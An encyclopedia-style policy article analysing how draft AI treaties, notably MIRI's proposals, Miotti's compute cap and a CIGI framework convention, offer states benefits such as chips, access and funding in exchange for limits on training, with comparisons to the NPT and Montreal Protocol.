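# Benefit-sharing and joint research provisions in draft AI treaties

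## The bargain of benefits for restraint

Benefit-sharing and joint research provisions in proposed treaties on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) offer states something in return for accepting limits on AI development. A state bound by a treaty is a party to it. The limit a state accepts is the restraint, which might be an agreement not to train AI models above a set size. What it is offered in return is the inducement, which can be access to AI systems, a share in a laboratory owned jointly by several states, or money and training. The consent of the frontier states, which host the developers of the most capable models, matters most. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies these states as chiefly the United States and China.

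Even a treaty against a common danger may need to offer states a benefit for joining. Dennis and colleagues point to a collective action problem: all states may gain if everyone follows the safety rules, but each has a reason to ignore them and leave compliance to the others. States with small AI industries also worry that joining will keep them permanently behind. Making access to AI conditional on joining gives states a stronger reason to join. It may also reduce racing, because a state that expects a share of the benefits has less to fear from losing. However, Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology has the opposite effect in some formal models of AI competition, because it can bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile.

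### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanges

The usual model is the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which divides states into two classes (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and under Article II it promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek or accept help in making them. Under Article III it also accepts safeguards, through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material in its civilian plants does not end up in weapons.

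In return, these states receive benefits set out mainly in Article IV. Its first paragraph preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they comply with Articles I and II. (In Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them.) This right requires nothing of the other parties, but the second paragraph adds obligations. All parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and those able to do so must help develop such uses further, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with regard to the needs of developing areas.

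The 1968 treaty is much more specific about restraint than about benefits, a difference that matters for drafting an AI clause. The original parties had to begin negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. Article IV, which covers benefits, has no date, quantity, price or named supplier. Article V shows that the drafters could be more exact about benefits. It covers peaceful nuclear explosions, which were then considered promising for large earthworks, and requires the charge for the explosive devices to be as low as possible and to exclude research and development costs.

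The NPT is unclear on whether a state that breaks its promises loses the benefits. Only the first paragraph of Article IV mentions conforming to Articles I and II. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, which sets out an American reading, still treats the exchange of technology, covered in the second paragraph, as conditional. Article III, however, clearly forbids every party to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

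The IAEA serves both suppliers and recipients. Its inspections give suppliers reason to believe that exported fuel stays in power stations, and they let honest recipients prove to their neighbours that they are complying. The agency also runs technical cooperation projects that build recipients' skills in nuclear energy. But the NPT itself assigns the agency only the inspections. Article IV mentions "international organizations" in general and makes none of them responsible for delivering the benefits.

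The NPT also offered non-nuclear states benefits other than technology. Under Article VI, all parties, including the nuclear powers, undertook to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Each non-nuclear state also gained neighbours that had renounced nuclear weapons. Because states had these other reasons to join, the number that did is weak evidence that offering peaceful technology persuades states to accept restraint.

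### Why drafters borrow it for AI

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents a draft treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all intellectual work. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit whose staff want to halt work towards such systems. The *Summary* compares the treaty to the nuclear non-proliferation agreements because both aim to stop a dangerous technology from spreading while preserving its benefits.

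A more practical reason is that AI development, like nuclear energy, depends on things an inspector can find. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that training the largest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. Each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield proposes an international AI agency with a "dual mandate" like the IAEA's, to spread benefits and to check compliance. Under a further proposed rule, similar to Article III of the NPT, only states that meet the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

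The nuclear analogy is weakest when it comes to the technology being shared. A state can have a power reactor without having a bomb. A plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it further for a weapon, but a country can run reactors on imported fuel and never own such a plant. With AI, the same model may be both useful and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker. An AI treaty that copied Article IV's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" could therefore spread the capability it is meant to contain.

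Much then depends on the form in which a state receives a model. Anyone who holds a copy of a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run the model, alter it and train away its safeguards without asking the developer. Dennis and colleagues note that once capabilities have spread widely in this way, restricting or recalling them becomes practically impossible.

The alternative is hosted access, in which the provider keeps the weights on its own machines and users send requests over a network. This is much safer for the provider, which can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or cut off a customer, but it leaves the recipient dependent on someone else's goodwill. That dependence became a practical concern in 2026, when Washington briefly imposed export licensing on foreign access to the models of the American developer Anthropic. CEIAS, a Central European think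 tank on Asia, cites the episode as one reason why China might look like the steadier partner. A treaty can partly reconcile the two interests by promising vetted models, which a treaty body or an agreed tester has examined and cleared, and by specifying when a provider may switch them off.

### Drawing the line by computation

If the same AI system has both harmless and dangerous uses, a treaty cannot separate them by type of system, so most proposals draw the line at training instead. A compute threshold limits the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. Belfield explains that regulators use this indirect measure because they often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release, whereas a developer can estimate the calculation in advance.

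*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), the full version of MIRI's draft, sets two thresholds for training compute. Developers may train freely below 10²² FLOP, need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and may not train new models above 10²⁴. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the lower threshold, so developers could train it again without approval. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the upper threshold. The agreement would prohibit new training on that scale but allow people to keep using existing models.

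That last point makes a bargain possible, because a treaty can restrict the training of new models while sharing out the use of existing ones. The distinction is imprecise, however. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of training, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models each year. Extra computation when a model is run also improves its mathematics and general reasoning, so a generous supply of chips "for use only" also increases what existing models can do.

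### Three things a treaty can share

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They divide the options into sharing the resources for developing AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the financial proceeds.

Development resources include computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Several states could, for example, jointly fund a pool of computing power, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, and give developers in poorer countries time on the machines. States that want their own AI industry will value this kind of help highly, but it is also the hardest kind to reconcile with a limit on training. Providing the computing power through the cloud reduces the difficulty, because the provider can check what jobs its customers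 run and can withdraw the service, which it cannot do with chips it has already shipped. Each resource achieves little without the others, so a ministry that receives chips also needs engineers who can use them.

Sharing access means letting people use systems that others have built, for example through a subsidised subscription to a hosted model. A subsidy that is small for the giver can be large for the user. In January 2025 a paid ChatGPT account cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. A subsidy would not reach everyone, since about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection. Leading models are also already on sale in most countries, many others are free to download, and prices have been falling. To give states a reason to sign, a treaty would have to promise better models, lower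 prices or more secure supply than the market does.

The third option is money, which recipients can spend on whatever they need most and which doesn't give anyone access to a model. Its weakness is that donors may not pay. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away a meaningful part of their profits above some very high level, such as a tangible fraction of world output. Recipients would then have to wait for profits that may never reach that level.

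Much benefit sharing is unrelated to restraint. Donors may want to speed up growth in poor countries, or to help them build and govern technology on their own terms, which Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination. Sharing becomes a bargain only when access depends on accepting common rules, and the bargain can then conflict with self-determination. A government that asks for help because it wants to train its own large models will not want to accept a ban on training them, whatever benefits it is offered in return.

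### Framework conventions and protocols

The value of such a promise depends partly on where in a treaty it appears. A framework convention sets out aims, general duties and a standing body, and leaves the detail to protocols, which are separate agreements that states later negotiate under the convention and join individually. For example, the 1992 UN climate convention declared an aim and set up regular conferences, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol then set numerical emissions targets for industrialised parties. The United States ratified the convention but never ratified the protocol.

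If an AI treaty of this type puts the benefits in the convention and the compute thresholds in a protocol, a state can accept the benefits without agreeing to the thresholds. If both are left to protocols, states have no reason to join the convention. Drafters who want an exchange have to put both promises in the same instrument, or expressly make the benefits conditional on ratifying the thresholds.

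### No such treaty is in force

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force trades AI benefits for limits on AI development. The closest to a general AI treaty is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026, and the European Union had ratified it a month earlier. Its parties take on duties about how public authorities and companies use AI, but it does not cap training or offer technology in return for a cap.

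In November 2026, advocates were still arguing for the exchange of benefits for restraint. The Russian daily Kommersant reported in the headline *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) that five years of talks on AI safety had brought no progress. Six days later, the lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both Washington and Beijing. The length of the restraint is also unsettled, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it still unclear which conditions should allow the limits to relax.

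Meanwhile, both frontier states are seeking partners without asking for any such limits. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, and its main functions are common technical standards, compatible systems and support for open-source software, according to the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. In June, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared commitment to a pro-growth approach. Both offers have few specifics so far. But a government that can hope for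 help from China or the United States while staying free to train whatever AI it likes will expect much more from a treaty that limits that freedom.

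## What the published drafts promise

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote the treaty drafts that come closest to offering AI benefits in exchange for restraint. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, cites many, including a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) and a plan by the campaign group PauseAI. Four texts from 2023 to 2025 contain general promises to share AI's benefits, very little about money and training, and fairly detailed rules on who may own chips.

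### General promises to share

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out thirteen articles that Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil. Parties would ban developing systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also MIRI's upper threshold, but they would also ban possessing and using them. They would therefore have to switch off GPT-4, and any benefits they shared would have to come from weaker models.

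Article VII deals with those benefits in a single sentence. Each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI globally. This obliges a party only to collaborate, so a party that negotiates honestly has kept its promise even if the talks produce nothing. The wording is closer to the NPT's disarmament clause than to its Article IV, which at least requires parties to facilitate an exchange.

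The word "globally" also gives a state that refuses the compute cap the same claim to the benefits as a state that accepts it, so the article offers states no reason to join. The rest of the text suggests that benefits were not a priority. The abstract lists the main provisions, down to communication channels and whistleblower protection, but omits benefit sharing. The article on the parties' annual meetings in Geneva puts the compute thresholds on the agenda but not the benefits.

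Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) discuss benefits in much more depth in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They argue that markets will leave many people without access to AI, citing 2023 figures that show 37% of people in Africa used the internet, against up to 91% in Europe. They also argue that companies have too little reason to make global public goods such as vaccines and green technology, and that a large share of the gains could go to whoever controls the most productive systems. They add that states are more likely to accept and honour a commitment to redistribute if they make it before the gains arrive, presumably because nobody yet knows exactly who will be paying.

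The outline of the convention includes very little of this. It gives one line each to three topics for possible protocols on benefits: access, global public goods and benefit sharing. The access protocol would "ensure widespread and equitable access to safe AI tools, capacity, skills, etc." (the "etc." is in the original). The paper describes all its protocol topics as illustrative.

The proposed order of negotiations makes this worse for a state that cares mainly about benefits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would negotiate a protocol on AI safety early, partly because states may find it easier to agree on avoiding catastrophe than on other matters. That protocol would bring licensing, monitoring and bans on the riskiest systems, and would allow only a joint laboratory to develop the tier just below. They note that governments can pursue several agreements at once, but the outline doesn't require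 it. A state could therefore face inspections before the access protocol had been drafted, and by then the argument for committing early would have been lost. The only service the outline describes concretely is an agency that would license and audit AI developers directly in countries with no accredited body of their own. This would help a poor state comply but wouldn't give it any AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that ways to make states take part still need to be developed.

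The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its subjects include beneficial use, human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact is a proposal without treaty text, so it is too early to tell whether "beneficial use" would oblige anyone to supply anything.

### Money and training

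*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Article III of the draft, which sets up an International Superintelligence Agency, ends with a clause on paying for capacity building, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a state needs to use AI itself. Member states "also have the option of making voluntary contributions" for AI safety research and for capacity building, including beneficial uses of safe AI, facilities for testing systems, and the exchange of good practice.

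States can give money without a treaty, so this option adds no duty. The list of purposes is also broad enough that a donor could spend its whole contribution on alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and nothing on training people abroad. The clause cites the IAEA's network of Nuclear Security Support Centres, which train people to guard nuclear material, as a loose model. The IAEA's technical cooperation projects would have been the closer precedent for an inducement.

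By contrast, every party must pay into the regular budget, on a scale based on the UN's, with a minimum and a maximum share. Even the poorest party would therefore have to pay something towards inspections, but would have no guarantee of help with its own use of AI.

MIRI's agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, drops the voluntary clause. It funds the regular budget solely from the assessed contributions of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Article III contains no other provision on money, and the commentary gives no reason for the change. The new text is cheaper for a poor state, which would pay nothing towards the central budget but would still bear the cost of finding and declaring its own chips. However, that state would no longer have a voluntary fund to apply to.

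A poorer state would also lose its vote under the November text. The book treaty has a conference that adopts the budget and gives each party one vote, so a majority of poorer states could at least try to move money towards training. The November text has no such conference. Its Executive Council decides policy and the budget by consensus, and can amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties, which may only recommend changes. Two governments could therefore agree to remove a benefit without the recipient's consent, which makes that benefit worth less than one that can't be changed unless the recipient agrees.

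In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path to the full agreement. At the second stage, states set up "pooled resource mechanisms" so that countries can benefit from AI without paying for fully independent programmes. Scher and colleagues call the path a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it, and no article of the agreement creates such a pool.

### Chips and uses reserved to parties

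Both texts from 2025 are far more definite about hardware. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, or carry out the AI activities that are acceptable under supervision. Under Article VI, the treaty's technical body would apply a presumption of approval to AI chip sales between parties and a presumption of denial to sales from parties to outsiders. Outsiders would need authorisation even to buy ordinary chips made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which include the processors in modern phones and laptops. Parties could trade those chips among themselves without restriction.

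A party may use its AI chips to run existing models and train new ones within the thresholds, and the technical body can make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Clusters equivalent to up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can stay outside the monitored sites. The November text adds a paragraph that permits and encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as the work does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

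Scher and colleagues twice call these rights a "positive incentive" to join. In their notes on Article VI, the incentive is that a party can make and own chips "without a protective response from other states". Under Article XII, if there is credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence, others may respond by sabotaging its systems, seizing its chips or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. So part of what a party gains is protection from the other parties. That may well persuade governments, but it is not a benefit they can show their voters.

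The offer also has a gap that matters for smaller states. Scher and colleagues point out that the agreement does not by itself stop non-parties from remotely renting chips in a party's data centres. They mention that parties could cut non-parties off from rented chips or hosted models, but the draft does not do this. A country that has no large data centres and only wants its schools and hospitals to use a good model could therefore stay out and remain a customer.

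States with AI industries of their own have more to gain from the chip rules. A presumption of approval could be very valuable to China, which US export controls have cut off from the most advanced American chips. But the presumption binds only the technical body. No article requires a party to sell chips or prevents it from refusing a national export licence, so the United States could join the agreement and keep its controls.

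Neither text gives parties a right to anyone else's models. Under Article XIII, the technical body would test models that parties have declared, but parties "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. This restriction is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets during testing. No other sentence in either treaty deals directly with one party's access to another's models.

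The right to train smaller models is weaker in the November text than in the earlier book treaty. Suppose a party wants to train a model for its own languages using 3 × 10²² FLOP, which exceeds the lower threshold and therefore requires approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, so the project would take about three weeks on half a million dollars' worth of chips. Under the book treaty, the project is approved automatically if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency may extend that period and the party can appeal against excessive delay. Under the November text, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the site and approve the project in writing, and either can refuse.

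A party can lose even the right to run existing models through no fault of its own. Article VII requires chips to be powered off wherever the technical body decides that current methods cannot verify their use. The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets the Executive Council limit the number of AI chips made each year, with room for replacements and "modest expansion". A state that joined to build up its computing power could therefore find few chips to buy. The book treaty has no such limit.

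### Seven questions for a benefit clause

The table scores each clause on seven questions: who owes the benefit, what the benefit is, how much of it is owed, by when it must arrive, who receives it, on what condition, and what the recipient can do if it never comes. An answer definite enough to rely on gets 2 points, a partial answer 1 and no answer 0, for a maximum of 14. The second paragraph of the NPT's Article IV is included for comparison.

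| Clause | Who | What | How much | By when | To whom | Condition | Remedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, Article VII | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, access protocol | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, voluntary contributions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, chips and supervised uses | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
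| Scher and colleagues, chips and supervised uses | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| NPT, Article IV(2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

These scores are judgements, and another reader might change several of them by a point. The gap between 2 and 8 is harder to dispute, and two rows show where it comes from.

Miotti's Article VII gets a point for "who" because it binds every party, though it doesn't name any of them as a supplier. It gets none for "what" because "effective measures" could mean anything from a research fund to a conference, and it sets no quantity or date. It names the whole world as the recipient, so no particular state has a claim. It also sets no conditions, so a party that broke the compute cap would remain eligible to benefit. The other point is for Article XII, which requires parties to consult each other about any dispute over the treaty, so a dissatisfied state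 could at least use it to complain.

The chip rules in the November agreement also score only one point for "who", because the technical body must favour approval but no party has to sell. The goods are clearly specified, since the text defines AI chips, leaves the finer detail to an annex, and measures capacity in H100-equivalents, but it guarantees no quantity. A party must give 14 days' notice of a transfer, but the technical body has no deadline for its answer, so "by when" scores nothing. Only parties qualify as buyers.

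The conditions are the best-drafted part. A party has 120 days to declare its large clusters and must then accept continuous monitoring. The Council can order a violator to give up hardware, and a state that withdraws must surrender or disable its large clusters during its twelve-month notice period. The text is weaker on remedies. A party can raise a concern about another party, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days. But if the Council blocked the chips, it would also decide the complaint.

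A high score means that a clause is definite, not that it is generous. Most states can already buy AI chips, so for them the chip rules mainly preserve access they would lose by staying out. The value of that access depends on whether the parties can deny chips to everyone else. Scher and colleagues have good reason to think they can, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. But Article VI binds only parties, and Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard for Taiwan to become one. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does with IAEA inspections. Without that arrangement, the strongest inducement in any of the four texts would depend on a supplier that the treaty does not bind.

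### Whether annexes can supply the detail

The introduction to the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the text as illustrative and says that its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law. The treaty leaves most of the details to annexes that are not fully written. On this point the introduction cites the NPT, which left the specifics of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the book came out, Scher called the work on the treaty still in progress. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary.

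A draft can fairly omit the price of a subscription or the number of training places. Such figures go out of date quickly, so they belong in an annex. In the book treaty, the conference can revise an annex on the Council's recommendation, whereas an amendment fails if a single party rejects it.

But an annex can only add detail to a duty that an article has created. The NPT's separate inspection agreements exist because Article III requires them, and Article IV does not require similar agreements for sharing benefits. Even if an annex to the book treaty listed training projects, paying for them would remain optional for the parties.

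The drafters put numbers for the restrictions in the main text. They explain that these are their best guesses, kept there to make the treaty feel more concrete. The articles specify the thresholds, the size of a cluster, the number of days allowed for declaring it, and a maximum of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Bracketed notes mark where an annex would have to give more detail, such as how to define an AI chip and how to destroy one, but none of them calls for an annex on benefits.

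A stronger defence is that MIRI's drafters expect other countries to sign mainly because they understand the danger, rather than for the benefits. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all of them, with access to AI infrastructure as an extra incentive and economic sanctions in reserve. If governments come to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, this seems right, and a training fund would hardly affect their decision. But Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. A government that thinks the danger is smaller or more distant will compare what it gives up with what it receives, and under the current drafts a country without large data centres would receive very little that it could not get without joining.

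## Deciding which states need an inducement and how large

A government weighing a treaty compares its prospects inside and outside it. It joins when V − C > O, where V is the value of membership, C is what the state gives up by accepting the restraint, and O is the outside option, or what the state can get without joining. To avoid counting a loss twice, C covers what the state could have built itself, and O covers what it can buy, download or receive from others.

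V consists of the inducement, which drafters control, and security. Because outsiders also become safer when members hold back, a state has reason to count only the extra security (S) that its own signature brings, through its own restraint or that of other states that would not have signed without it. The inducement then has to exceed C + O − S.

For a frontier state, both S and C are very large. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China observed an agreement, it would last until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

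The next developer would be in a middle power with its own AI industry, such as France. Such a state would give up a lot by holding back, but the treaty could fail without it, because it might catch up and could supply the other states that stayed out. A state with no developers gives up little today except the chance to build large models later, and signing adds almost nothing to its own security. Its decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the inducement is better than what it can get elsewhere.

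### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented and are in billions of dollars a year. In the first case, the parties refuse to supply AI to outsiders. In the second, good models are available to everyone.

| | State with no developers | Middle power | Frontier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Extra security (S) | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Cost of restraint (C) | 1 | 8 | 200 |
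| Outside option (O), outsiders refused | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Outside option (O), good models available | 5.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Gain from joining, outsiders refused | +4 | +1 | −97 |
| Gain from joining, good models available | −0.5 | −5 | −100 |

The two smaller states join in the first case and stay out in the second, although the treaty offers them the same inducement in both. In the second case, a slightly larger inducement would persuade the state with no developers to join, but the middle power would need one 50 percent larger. The frontier state stays out in both cases, and the supply of models from abroad has little effect on its decision.

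A government will also discount a promise it doubts. If the state with no developers thinks it has an even chance of receiving the promised benefits, it will count the 6 as 3. The parties would then have to promise it more than 13 if it can get good models elsewhere, but only a little over 4 if outsiders get nothing. Making the promise more believable, by naming a supplier and a date, may require less of the parties than making it larger.

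### The outside option in late 2026

In December 2026, a state can get good AI without joining a treaty. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Companies sell hosted access to stronger models in most countries. The American AI Opportunity Partnership and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization also offer help without asking for limits on training. For a ministry that wants software for schools or clinics, a model some months out of date is probably good enough.

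An effective treaty would make this option last longer. Normally a downloaded model loses value as newer ones overtake it. If the parties stopped training larger models, an outsider with a copy from 2026 would stay only some months behind them, though better methods and smaller models could widen the gap. The parties would have more control over hosted access and sales of the chips outsiders need to run their copies at scale than over the copies themselves.

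Benefit-sharing may still be needed even if markets spread AI. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish deliberate sharing from the passive spread of AI through markets, and doubt that markets will do enough for poorer countries. Companies expect low profits and regulatory risk there, and few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems.

The redundancy argument seems right about models that companies already sell. It is weaker for models that developers withhold because people could easily misuse them, for protection against a sudden cut-off, and for training local engineers. In the worked example, the treaty's offer to the state with no developers is worth only 0.5 more than the market's, which is less than the small amount that state loses by accepting restraint.

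Some states without frontier developers can also demand more than their AI research capacity alone would justify. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe India as the largest open market for technology giants and the second-largest market for OpenAI. They suggest that it could use this position to ask for frontier models and for the means to develop its own. They also describe benefit-sharing as a form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China. As the two compete for partners, each improves what other states can get without a treaty, so the treaty has to offer more. Developing countries also make demands jointly at the United Nations.

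### Restricting trade with outsiders

Parties can lower the value of staying out as well as raise the value of membership. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did both. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* lists easier trade, technical advice and financial aid among the benefits for members, and calls the ban on trade with non-members a "stick". The financial aid came through a Multilateral Fund.

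The ban in UNEP's *Article 4* proceeds in stages. Parties had to stop importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting those chemicals to them in 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, and parties that did not object to the list had to ban imports of these products from non-parties. By 1994 they had to decide whether it was feasible to restrict goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. The article also forbids new subsidies, aid or credit for exporting equipment that would help non-parties produce the chemicals.

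Two further paragraphs would be useful in an AI treaty. Under paragraph 8, the parties may trade with a non-party if their meeting finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted the data to show it. The penalty therefore falls on states that refuse the controls, and a state that accepts them but cannot ratify, perhaps for domestic reasons, can avoid it. Under paragraph 9, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. This prevents a state from joining the main agreement for its trade benefits and then rejecting later limits, as it could under a framework convention with optional protocols.

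Brack concludes in a report that these trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting signatories. The economist Scott Barrett also thinks the protocol has lessons for climate negotiators, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The Paris Agreement has no comparable penalty for countries that leave the effort to others.

An AI treaty could copy the early stages more easily than the later ones. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, and a provider can refuse a foreign customer. Products that contain code from a forbidden model are much harder to identify, and a car designed with such a model looks like any other car.

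### Certification as a condition of trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to AI in the most detail. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies. The organization would check whether a country had put agreed minimum standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

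Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration can then bar the airlines of a country that falls short, so any state whose airlines want to fly to the United States has a reason to meet the standards.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. In most agreements, each member would prefer that others punish violators. Under this rule, a state that did not enact the trade restrictions would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default and states would have to organise to avoid it. But they concede that if a few key markets left, others could follow, leaving at best a weaker version in which enforcement is voluntary.

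Trager and colleagues propose a milder restraint than MIRI's draft. They give 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of the level above which developers would need a licence, whereas MIRI's draft would ban new training above that level. Poorer states could join at low cost because the organisation would monitor companies on behalf of governments without their own regulator. The organisation or another body would also share safe AI technologies.

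However, Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient, because governments also apply other tests. A certified China could still face American export controls. Belfield also treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive, but acknowledges that his proposals would be much less effective if developers found ways to make frontier models without such large concentrations of computing power.

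### Rewards compared with exclusion

As membership grows, rewards become more expensive because each new member expects a share, while the threat of exclusion becomes stronger because outsiders have fewer partners left. If the threat of a trade ban persuades states to join, the ban is never imposed on them, so it can cost treaty members little. This suggests offering the largest rewards to the first states whose participation matters and relying more on exclusion later.

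Cutting off supply to states outside the treaty works only if the main suppliers take part. If the United States refused to supply these states while China continued, most of them would lose little by staying out. Exclusion would also hurt countries that pose almost no danger, so a drafter would need a provision like Article 4, paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol to exempt non-parties that comply with the treaty's rules.

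Scher and colleagues solve the supplier problem by starting with a coalition of both frontier states, which would draw in other states with benefits and, if needed, sanctions. The coalition would try to suppress AI development in any state that still refused. This might well work on most smaller states once the two suppliers agreed, but the plan leaves open how to bring in those two.

### Evidence on joining and on results

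In a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues tested which treaties achieve their aims. They searched for every quantitative evaluation of treaties among more than two countries and analysed 224 studies. To compare very different outcomes, they converted the results into z-statistics, which measure how far a result lies from zero relative to its uncertainty, and pooled these across six policy areas.

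Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. They compared complaint, oversight, transparency and enforcement mechanisms within those five areas, and only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was associated with better results.

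Trager and colleagues cite this study in support of trade penalties, and it does support them, but only indirectly. Trade treaties often cover matters on which each party gains by complying, so attaching a trade penalty to a limit on AI would not necessarily make the limit work like a trade treaty. The averages can also obscure exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that many people regard as a success. And the study measured the effects of treaties, not what persuaded states to join them.

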